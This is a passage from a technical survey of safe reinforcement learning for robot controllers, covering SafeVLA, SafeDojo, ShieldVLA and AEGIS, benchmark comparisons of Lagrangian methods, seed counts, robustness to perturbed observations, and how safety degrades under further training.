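| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
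| FLaRe with costs subtracted from reward | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

Averaged over the three tasks, SafeVLA's safety cost was 83.6% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was 3 percentage points higher. But a budget set this way still allows more than eight violations per fetch episode. Another table in the paper also gives SafeVLA's fetch cost as 8.98, which would be slightly over the budget of about 8.67.

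Stronger models are not always safer. On fetch tasks, FLaRe succeeded four times as often as the imitation-only model, but its safety cost was three times as high.

The choice of training scenes strongly affected both safety and success. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method to train in single rooms without the five hazards, the safety cost on the search task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and success fell to 64.5%. This test removed both the hazards and the other rooms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the hazards. In a separate comparison, the adjustable multipliers led to higher success than any fixed penalty that met the same budget.

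Zhang and colleagues also built scenes in which every policy failed at its task. SafeVLA's average cost there was 2.2, while FLaRe's was 71.7 because its robot kept colliding. They conclude that SafeVLA's safety is largely independent of whether it succeeds. Their statistical test gives weaker support for this. Cost and success had a correlation of −0.18 (p = 0.014), which they treat as no correlation because they set the significance threshold at 0.01, but it would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05.

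Unfamiliar colours, lighting and materials raised the average search cost to 2.9, which is over the budget of 2.3 but far below FLaRe's cost in ordinary scenes.

### Training on predicted video

SafeVLA needs a simulator in which the robot can crash thousands of times. SafeDojo instead trains the policy on predicted video, using a world model that generates the frames a camera would record:

1. The VLA samples 16 rollouts from the same starting image and instruction, in chunks of eight actions.
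2. A video model with 14 billion weights predicts one frame per action.
3. A classifier scores each frame for task success. The average score is the rollout's reward, r.
4. A small network estimates the probability of contact at each step from the world model's internal state and the proposed actions. The average of the 16 highest probabilities is the rollout's cost, c.

Averaging only the highest contact probabilities keeps the safety cost high even when a collision is short. If 16 steps of a 240-step rollout have a contact probability of 0.9 and the rest have zero, this cost is 0.9, whereas averaging over the whole rollout would give 0.06.

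For each group of tasks, the world model and the contact network were trained on 1,500 simulated episodes, half of which included collisions. Policy training then needed no further unsafe episodes, whereas one SafeVLA training run on the same simulated tasks produced 4,282.

### Comparing rollouts within a group

SafeDojo updates the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic. GRPO samples several rollouts from the same start and measures how much better or worse each one is than the group's average. Girgis and colleagues adapted it to constrained problems by normalising reward and cost separately, and SafeDojo uses the same idea:

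A_r = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

A_c = (c − mean of c) / (standard deviation of c)

A = A_r − λA_c

The means and standard deviations are computed over one group of rollouts. The combined advantage A then goes into PPO's clipped objective. The multiplier λ is updated as in PPO-Lagrangian, with a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05.

A simpler method gives each rollout the score r − λc and normalises that score. The two methods can disagree about which rollouts to reinforce. Here are four invented rollouts with λ = 0.5:

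| Rollout | r | c | r − 0.5c | A, normalised after combining | A, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More progress, contact | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.15 | −0.45 | +0.5 |
| More progress, no contact | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 | +1.34 | +1.5 |
| Less progress, contact | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.05 | −1.34 | −1.5 |
| Less progress, no contact | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 | +0.45 | −0.5 |

A weight of 0.5 is meant to make cost count half as much as reward. Separate normalisation does this, so it ranks the rollout with contact and more progress above the one with no contact and less progress. The simpler method reverses that order because costs vary four times as much as rewards in this group, which makes cost count twice as much as reward. The mean cost of 0.5 is over the budget, so λ rises to 0.515. If later groups look the same, separate normalisation starts to discourage the first rollout once λ passes 1.

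The simpler method distorts the effect of λ even more when all four rollouts have the same reward, because only the cost varies and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. The advantages are then −1 for contact and +1 for no contact, whether λ is 0.01 or 10. Normalising reward and cost separately gives −λ and +λ, so a small multiplier has a small effect.

Girgis and colleagues saw this problem in their gridworld, where the agent was allowed to step on lava or run low on battery in 1% of cases. With the simpler method, both rates soon fell almost to zero even though the multipliers were small, so the agent used almost none of its budget. With separate normalisation, the rates rose towards their limits and training was more stable across five runs.

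They also fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight vision-language model for driving and scored it from 0 to 1 on safety and progress together. Separate normalisation scored 0.774 on real scenes and 0.516 on synthetic ones, while the simpler method scored 0.743 and 0.436. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a critic, scored 0.737 and 0.536, so the group-relative method had no clear advantage over it. On real scenes, separate normalisation kept the car on drivable ground 92.8% of the time, below the 99% target.

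### What SafeDojo achieved

The simulated tests used SafeLIBERO, in which a robot arm handles household objects with an obstacle nearby. With obstacles placed as in training, SafeDojo completed 53.3% of episodes without contact with the obstacle, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA's method and 39.0% for the starting policy. With obstacles in new positions, SafeDojo completed 49.6% and SafeVLA's method 49.5%, a difference of one episode in 800.

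The gap was larger on real robot arms. Over 50 trials per method, SafeDojo completed 70% without contact, SafeVLA 36% and the starting policy 10%. WoVR completed 66% of its trials but only 22% without contact, so again skill at a task didn't ensure safety. These figures are rough because each method had only ten trials per task.

SafeDojo trained a separate network for each simulated task, so the results don't show that one general-purpose policy can learn all the tasks at once.

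The multiplier λ also had little time to adjust, because training lasted only 20–100 updates. On one task, starting λ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 led to safe success rates of 38%, 58% and 26%. The designer therefore still has to tune the starting value, much as with the weight of a fixed penalty. Fixing the multiplier lowered safe success on this task from 48% to 46%, probably a difference of one episode out of 50.

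### Safety scores from a vision-language model

SafeDojo's contact network needs recorded collisions with a label for every step. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replaced these labels with the judgement of a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images. For navigation, the model rates each camera frame from 0 to 1 on five questions, each with a fixed weight:

- How close is the nearest obstacle? (5)
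- Is the robot touching an obstacle? (5)
- Is it heading towards one? (4)
- How little room does it have to manoeuvre? (3)
- Could part of an obstacle be hidden? (2)

The weighted sum ρ runs from 0 to 19. Converting it to a safety margin requires one label per episode for whether anything unsafe happened. The method fits two numbers, a and b, so that 1/(1 + e^(−(aρ + b))) predicts the label, and sets the margin to −(aρ + b). With a = 0.5 and b = −4, for example, a frame with ρ = 5 has a margin of 1.5 (safe), and a frame with ρ = 12 has a margin of −2 (unsafe).

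A reachability critic, Q_s, then learns to predict the lowest margin that will follow an action. Positive values of Q_s mean safe, whereas positive values of V_h mean unsafe. As in *Safe Score Matching*, the critic determines which objective the policy is trained on. If Q_s for the policy's average action is above a small threshold, PPO trains on the task reward alone. Otherwise, training minimises −βQ_s.

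The weight β rises when the average cost exceeds a budget. ShieldVLA therefore still has a kind of multiplier, but it applies only in states that the critic flags as unsafe. The loss has no safety penalty in other states, which should make the policy less conservative. The vision-language model and the critic are needed only during training.

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA on five simulated benchmarks, with 200 test episodes each:

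| Benchmark | SafeVLA: success / cost | ShieldVLA: success / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple car seen from above | 22% / 2.66 | 32% / 1.30 |
| Small wheeled robot | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.90 |
| Navigation in a home | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 |
| Fetching in a home | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.50 |

ShieldVLA reports a 57% lower safety cost on average and a success rate 0.13 higher. The success figure matches the paper's table, but the cost reductions in the table average 47%, or 55% if calculated from total costs. ShieldVLA counted an episode as a success only if it had no violations, which probably explains why it lists SafeVLA's fetch success as 34%, while SafeVLA's own paper reports 63.7%. The simple car experiment used a small network rather than a full VLA. ShieldVLA's results were consistent across three training runs, while SafeVLA gives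 a single figure for each benchmark.

In further tests with the wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic but used it as an ordinary penalty in every state. Success was 33% and the cost was 7.80, about half of SafeVLA's cost at almost the same success rate. Switching between objectives raised success to 54% and lowered the cost only a little. The critic therefore seems to account for most of the safety gain, and the switching for most of the gain in success.

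The vision-language model's contribution is less clear. On frames from shortly before contact, the best version ranked a dangerous frame above a safe one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A smaller model reached at most 55%, yet the policy trained with it was nearly as good, with 56% success and a cost of 7.59.

Tayal and Nambi also replaced the scores with a plain collision signal. Cost and success both fell sharply for the wheeled robot and the arm. But on the fetch task, success rose from 49% to 60% and cost rose from 5.50 to 7.14. So the scores help the policy complete its task in some settings, but they aren't always better than a collision signal.

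### Adding a constraint layer at run time

Fine-tuning makes violations less likely but can't rule them out. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, object that it treats safety as a soft penalty, so in an unfamiliar scene the robot depends on how well its network generalises. Retraining is also expensive and has to be repeated for each model. They instead add a layer called AEGIS that checks every action of an existing VLA:

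1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and names the obstacle most likely to be in the way.
2. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape.
3. The software encloses the obstacle in the smallest possible ellipsoid and uses another ellipsoid for the robot's gripper.
4. At each step, the layer finds the permitted action u closest to the VLA's action u_VLA:

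minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h

The gap between the ellipsoids, h, acts as a control barrier function. With a gap of 5 centimetres, the gripper may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. At 1 centimetre the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at zero the gap may not shrink. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO with π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model with no safety training. AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Task success improved because collisions had often knocked objects over or blocked the target.

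The gripper provably can't hit the obstacle if the layer has identified the right obstacle and both ellipsoids completely enclose their objects. The collisions in the other 31% of episodes happened when these assumptions failed, or when a part of the arm that the layer doesn't model hit something. The run-time guarantee therefore depends on perception, which is itself probabilistic.

*SafeDojo* makes this the main objection to such layers, because they need precise geometry and camera calibration. Its own tests of AEGIS used OpenVLA-OFT, trained beforehand on collision-free demonstrations. These are the averages with obstacles placed as in training:

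| Method | No collision | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| Starting policy with AEGIS | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |

AEGIS prevented the most collisions but completed the fewest tasks, although it had raised the success rate in Hu and colleagues' tests. The starting policies may explain the difference. In those tests, π0.5 collided in 83% of episodes, so preventing collisions rescued many tasks. The policy in this table collided in only 36%, which left fewer failures to prevent and more collision-free episodes that AEGIS could disrupt. Both results call for some caution because each paper tested its own method against a rival's.

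A run-time layer can block only the hazards that its model describes. An ellipsoid can represent a milk carton, but not the chance that a nudge will knock a knife off a table. SafeVLA can learn from that hazard if the simulator detects the fall. But for a known obstacle with a measurable shape, a run-time layer can correct an action that training failed to prevent. *SafeDojo* recommends combining its training with run-time monitoring and human oversight.

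A policy may need further training to work well with a safety layer. Hu and colleagues found that their safety layer, AEGIS, sometimes steered the arm into positions that the VLA had rarely seen in training, such as unusually high above the table. The robot avoided the obstacle but then moved erratically and failed its task. They suggest adding such positions to the training data so that the policy learns to continue the task from them.

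## Testing a trained controller and comparing methods

The inventors of a method usually run its first experiments and choose the tasks, the budget and the rival methods' settings. A shared benchmark fixes the tasks, so other people can repeat the comparison.

### Safety Gym and the budget of 25

Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019, became the standard benchmark. As Achiam describes it, a simulated robot moves around an arena and must reach a series of goals, press the highlighted one of several buttons, or push a box to a target. The robot is Point, which can turn and drive; Car, which steers with two separately driven wheels; or the four-legged Doggo. The arena contains hazard areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Each step with an unsafe interaction is assigned a cost of 1. The layout changes at the start of every episode,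 so a policy can't memorise a safe route.

Combining three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter gives 18 environments with a safety cost. Safety-Gymnasium, a newer suite from 2023, has similar navigation tasks and adds walking and running robots with a speed limit.

Episodes in the 2019 study lasted 1,000 steps and the budget was 25, so a policy could act unsafely in 2.5% of its steps. Many later studies kept the budget of 25, even for tasks with different episode lengths and cost functions.

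A standard results figure plots three curves for each method against the number of training steps:

- the average return,
- the average cost per episode, with a dashed line at the budget, and
- the cost rate, which is the total cost since training began divided by the number of steps.

A cost rate of 0.025 or less means the average training episode was within budget. Achiam acknowledges that steady costs and wildly oscillating ones can produce the same rate.

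To combine results from the 18 tasks, the study divided each one by the result for PPO trained without a safety cost. A method with an excess of 0.1 therefore exceeded the budget by a tenth as much as ordinary PPO did.

| Method | Return | Excess over budget | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
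| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The two Lagrangian methods nearly met the budget, while CPO removed only about 40% of the excess. This contradicted CPO's original experiments from 2017. Achiam, who helped invent CPO, suspected errors in its approximation of the cost. The 2019 version of CPO also left out the safety margin that had helped in 2017.

CPO's return was three times as high as PPO-Lagrangian's, but a policy that exceeds the cost budget can earn reward that a safe one has to give up. The study therefore ranked any policy over budget below every policy within it. PPO-Lagrangian's low cost was sometimes a sign of failure, since its return was zero on the six Doggo tasks. The study was also a weak test of how much return a safe policy can earn, because it used three training runs per task and hand-tuned settings.

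### Return–cost frontiers

The highest return available at each cost forms a curve called the return–cost frontier, or Pareto frontier. In the speed example, the frontier is 10√C − C, where C is the cost, and its slope is 5/√C − 1.

| Budget | Best return | Slope | Return gained by exceeding the budget by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

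If return rises steeply with safety cost, a method that slightly exceeds the limit on safety cost looks much better than its rivals. Methods on a flat part of the trade-off curve have almost the same return even when their safety costs are quite different.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured the frontiers of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They trained PPO with 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten random-number seeds for each weight. They then compared the best of these weights with a plain multiplier and a PID multiplier, at two budgets per task. The March 2026 version reports 2,480 runs in all.

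The frontiers had different shapes. With the point robot circling in a restricted area, the return rose steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then levelled off. On the button task, the slope was roughly constant. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the frontier was steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. The argument behind the zero-duality-gap theorem implies that the true frontier can't get steeper as the cost increases, so Hopper's curve probably reflects both the task and how well training worked at each weight.

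Here are six of the 16 comparisons, with return first and cost second:

| Task and budget | Fixed weight | Plain multiplier | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| PointGoal, 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| PointButton, 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| PointButton, 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 |
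| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |

On PointGoal with a budget of 10, the PID multiplier earned more than three times the return of the plain multiplier, but its cost was almost three times the budget. The higher cost accounts for most of the difference in return, since each of the three methods earns about 23 when its cost is around 25 (second row).

No update rule was best in all 16 comparisons. Among the methods whose average cost was within budget, the plain multiplier had the highest return in seven comparisons, the PID multiplier in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining comparison, PointGoal with a budget of 25, all three methods slightly exceeded the budget.

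These results are limited evidence about PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 with no derivative term. When the cost exceeds the budget by 17, that integral term raises λ by 0.0017 per update. A plain multiplier with their step size of 0.035 would raise it by about 0.6, unless the software rescales the step. The PID multiplier was therefore slow as well as weakly damped, which probably explains why it missed the tighter budget on PointGoal.

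The averages also hide large differences between runs. With a fixed weight, HalfCheetah's average cost is 284, but the standard deviation across the ten seeds is 428. If all ten costs were between 0 and 400, the standard deviation could be at most about 211, so at least one run must have exceeded the budget of 400. Each figure is also an average over the last 5% of training, so it mixes many successive policies and includes their exploration.

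### CRAX

Repeating an experiment with many random seeds is slow on a CPU. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved the whole simulation to a GPU, where simple tasks run at about a million steps per second. They estimate that their full evaluation took two weeks on one GPU and would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one task, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping two, three or four of its feet off the floor. The team trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and called it safe on a task if its average cost was below the budget of 25. In the last column of the table, which is calculated from their detailed results, costs up to 5% over the budget also count as safe.

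| Method | Best safe return (of 24 settings) | Safe | Safe with 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 100% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1 | 79% | 96% |
| FOCOPS, a trust-region method | 6 | 83% | 92% |
| P3O, a penalty on excess cost | 8 | 71% | 79% |
| CRPO, which switches objectives | 3 | 58% | 83% |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| PPO with Sauté RL | 1 | 25% | 25% |
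| PPO, no safety cost | 2 | 12% | 12% |

PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost budget most reliably but had the best safe return in only two settings. On the second level of the goal task, its return was 16.7 with a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS had a return of 73.3 with a cost of 24.6. P3O had the best safe return most often, but it exceeded the budget in seven settings, by up to 16%.

A strict cost limit of 25 can decide a ranking by itself. On the easiest goal task, FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 but a cost of 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. If costs up to 5% over the limit are allowed, the PID multiplier is almost as safe as the plain one. Counting wins can also mislead. P3O won the hardest six-legged task with a return of 0.1, while PPO without a safety cost had a return of 15.6.

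PPO without a safety cost won on two tasks because it happened to meet the budget. In such a task the budget doesn't restrict the policy, so the comparison measures only how well each method learns to walk. But a safe method can get a higher return than PPO. On the second level of the goal task, PPO's return was only 30.0, less than half of what FOCOPS achieved within budget. A constraint can't raise the best possible return, so PPO's return must have been well below the best possible.

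PPO's own settings may be responsible. Tomilin and colleagues varied one setting at a time on three tasks, with three seeds each. On the box-pushing task, lowering PPO's clip ε from 0.3 to 0.1 had a dramatic effect:

| Method | Return with ε = 0.3 | Return with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 |

FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip, earned 50.3 in the same experiment, more than all three methods at the first setting but less than all three at the second. Costs stayed within about one unit of the budget throughout. By comparison, a tenfold change in the multiplier's learning rate only moved PPO-Lagrangian's return between 23.7 and 39.4. The main CRAX comparison used ε = 0.3, so FOCOPS's lead on box-pushing may be due more to that choice than to how it handles costs.

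### How many runs are enough

Tomilin and colleagues also trained every method with 20 seeds on the eight easiest settings and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average result. The interval's half-width was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

The usual formula for the half-width of the confidence interval is t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between runs, n is the number of runs and t is a correction for small samples. The factor t/√n is 2.5 for three runs, 1.2 for five, 0.7 for ten and 0.5 for twenty, so the first few added runs usually narrow the interval most. However, s is also estimated from the runs, and on two tasks the interval was narrower with three runs than with twenty because the first three happened to give similar results.

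Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of a method's average cost but doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Suppose a method's final costs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 3. About 37% of runs would end above 25, even if a thousand runs confirmed the mean. To keep 95% of runs below 25, the designer would have to train with a budget of about 20. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should tighten the budget in this way.

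### A test procedure

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. Train a policy without a safety term. If it already meets the budget, choose a smaller budget.
2. Test at least two budgets, one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flat. For the goal task, Spoor and colleagues recommend 15 and 40.
3. Tune the base algorithm's settings, such as PPO's clip, for every method.
4. Train with at least five seeds, and with ten or more if the results vary widely. Report the share of runs over budget.
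5. Freeze each final network and test it on new episodes. Report the share of episodes over budget and the average cost of the worst 5%.
6. If the controller will learn on a real machine, report the costs during training too.

Steps 4 and 5 need separate figures because an average can hide different problems. Suppose three methods have ten runs each and a budget of 25:

| Method | Average cost | Runs over budget | Episodes over budget | Average of worst 5% |
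|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every episode costs 24 | 24 | 0% | 0% | 24 |
| B: nine runs cost 15 per episode, one costs 105 | 24 | 10% | 10% | 105 |
| C: in every run, 80% of episodes cost 5 and 20% cost 100 | 24 | 0% | 20% | 100 |

An engineer using method B can discard the bad network after testing. Method C produces no good network, so it needs a different constraint, such as a limit on the worst episodes.

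Showing that failures are rare takes many test episodes. If none of n independent episodes exceeds the budget, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. CRAX uses 128 test episodes per policy, so it can rule out only failure rates above about 2.3%. Showing that fewer than one episode in 1,000 exceeds the budget takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

### Disturbed observations

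A real sensor is never exact. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, tested how much harm small errors can do. They left the true state s alone and gave the policy a false observation s̃ in which no number differed from the true one by more than ε. One of their attacks picks the most dangerous false observation:

s̃ = the observation within ε of s that maximises E[ Q_c(s, a) ], with a drawn from π(a | s̃)

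The attack finds s̃ by backpropagating through the cost critic and the policy, as training does, but it changes the observation instead of the weights. A second attack uses the reward critic Q_r to search for the observation that leads to the highest reward.

An attack that raises the return of the best policy within a budget must push it over that budget, because that policy by definition already has the highest return possible within it. The attack is also hard to notice, since the robot appears to be doing its job unusually well.

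The team attacked policies that PPO with a PID multiplier had trained to almost zero cost. ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. The table shows return and cost with and without the reward-raising attack. The last two columns cover policies trained while the cost-raising attack disturbed their observations.

| Task | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attack | Training under attack, no attack | Training under attack, attack |
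|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 506 / 0 | 549 / 0.02 |
| Drone, running | 346 / 0 | 359 / 79 | 263 / 0 | 282 / 13 |
| Ant, running | 703 / 1.3 | 714 / 121 | 615 / 0 | 676 / 5.3 |
| Car, circling | 447 / 1.3 | 296 / 89 | 270 / 0 | 248 / 9.0 |

On the running tasks, the attack greatly raised the cost without reducing the return. Training under attack removed most of the added cost but lowered the return by 10% to 40% when there was no attack. Training with random noise of the same size gave little protection, and the car's cost under attack was still 184.

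These are worst cases, since the attacker knows the policy and both critics. Random errors of the same size did much less damage on most tasks. Testing with random noise can therefore miss a serious weakness, while a deliberate attack exaggerates the danger from an ordinary faulty sensor. Liu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the added cost. It grows with ε and with how sharply the policy's action probabilities change when the observation changes, so a policy that reacts smoothly is harder to mislead.

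### Changed dynamics

Motors wear out, and a simulator never matches the real machine exactly. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a robot arm moved from simulation to real hardware may still place objects accurately while exceeding its force limits. A test that measures only task success would not detect these violations.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) changed the robot during training in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. Every million steps, HalfCheetah either lost its back or front leg or got it back, while the speed limit stayed the same. Ant lost two legs at a time. The table shows the final return and total training cost for each condition, averaged over five seeds. "Forgetting" is the drop in return when an earlier condition comes back, as a share of the return the policy had gained in that condition.

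| Method | HalfCheetah: return / cost / forgetting | Ant: return / cost / forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 / 7,368 / 0.24 | 3,282 / 9,181 / 0.02 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 496 / 0.59 | 2,709 / 886 / 0.30 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 / 831 / 0.28 | 2,676 / 1,010 / 0.00 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1,488 / 577 / 0.24 | 2,689 / 801 / 0.01 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 393 / 0.18 | 2,690 / 312 / 0.05 |

The safety methods cut costs by around 90%, even though the robot kept changing. Safe EWC, which the team developed, had the lowest cost. It subtracts five times the cost from the reward and uses elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a penalty on changing weights that mattered in earlier conditions:

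Σ_i (k/2)·F_i·(θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i at the end of an earlier condition, F_i measures how strongly that weight affected the policy's actions, and k sets the strength of the penalty.

A speed limit is an easy test of safety after damage, because a robot that has lost a leg usually runs more slowly. Coursey and colleagues also tested the methods on a robot arm that had to close a tap, press a button and shut a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. PPO succeeded in 89% of attempts and CPO in 85%, but CPO's total penalty for unsafe behaviour was still about 60% of PPO's. PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in only 12% and the PID multiplier in 1%. No method was both safe and useful, though the penalties varied so much between runs that their exact ranking is uncertain.

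Running a new policy on the real machine to measure its cost there is dangerous if the policy is unsafe. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) instead estimate the cost from data that the current, safe policy has already collected. Their method, Dejavu, weights each recorded action by the new policy's probability of taking it divided by the current policy's, the same kind of ratio that PPO clips.

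Suppose the fast route has a cost of 6 and the slow route has a cost of 2. The current policy takes the fast route on 20% of trips and the slow route on the rest, while the new policy would take the fast route on 40%. Each recorded fast trip then has a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each slow one has a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weighted average is 0.2 × 2 × 6 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 2 = 3.6, which is the new policy's average cost.

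With limited data the estimate could be too low by chance, so Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound and approves the new policy only if the bound is within the budget. The bound remains valid however often the engineer checks it, so data collection can stop as soon as the policy passes. Each test uses part of a fixed allowance for error. If the total allowance is 5%, the chance of ever approving an over-budget policy stays below 5%, even over an unlimited series of updates. A poor simulator increases the amount of data needed but doesn't weaken this guarantee.

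However, the weights multiply over many steps. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the episode's weight is about 14,000. Tangri and Calliess therefore keep the new policy close to the current one during training and cap the weights. If the cap takes effect, it makes the estimated cost too low, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also covers only the average cost, and only if the machine's dynamics don't change after the test.

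### Further training on reward alone

Later training can make a safe network unsafe. In the speed example, suppose an engineer removes the cost term once the robot reaches the best permitted speed of 2. The reward gradient at that speed is 6, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the speed to 2.6 and the cost to 6.76. After ten steps the cost is about 22, more than five times the budget.

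Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. They started with a policy that never fell in, then used PPO to train it on a second grid with holes in different places. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. All three ways of continuing the training solved the second grid every time, but they had very different effects on the first:

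| Further training | Safe choices in dangerous states, first grid | Safe episodes, first grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| PPO | 88% | 10% |
| PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

With ordinary PPO, wrong choices in 12% of the dangerous states were enough to make nine of the ten trained policies fall into a hole. The network's input indicated which grid it was on, so the network could in principle have kept its old behaviour on the old grid. The EWC penalty helped, but a strong enough reward can still outweigh it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) also reports that less forgetting doesn't reliably preserve safety.

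In a second task, the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones. After further training with PPO, every test episode on the original layout was still safe, but the policy chose a dangerous action in 7% of the states where one was available. The episodes did not reveal this damage because the policy never reached those states from its usual starting point. It could have reached them from a different one, so a safety test should also place the controller directly in such states.

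SafeAdapt prevents this loss of safety by finding a range for each weight. Any network whose weights all stay within their ranges chooses a safe action in every dangerous state of the first task. After each training step, SafeAdapt moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest edge. Anisimov and colleagues prove that this preserves safety on the first task, although on larger grids the agent did somewhat worse on the second task. The proof requires a finite list of states with every unsafe action labelled. Nobody has such a list for a robot that steers by camera, so its engineers have to repeat the original safety tests after every round of further training.
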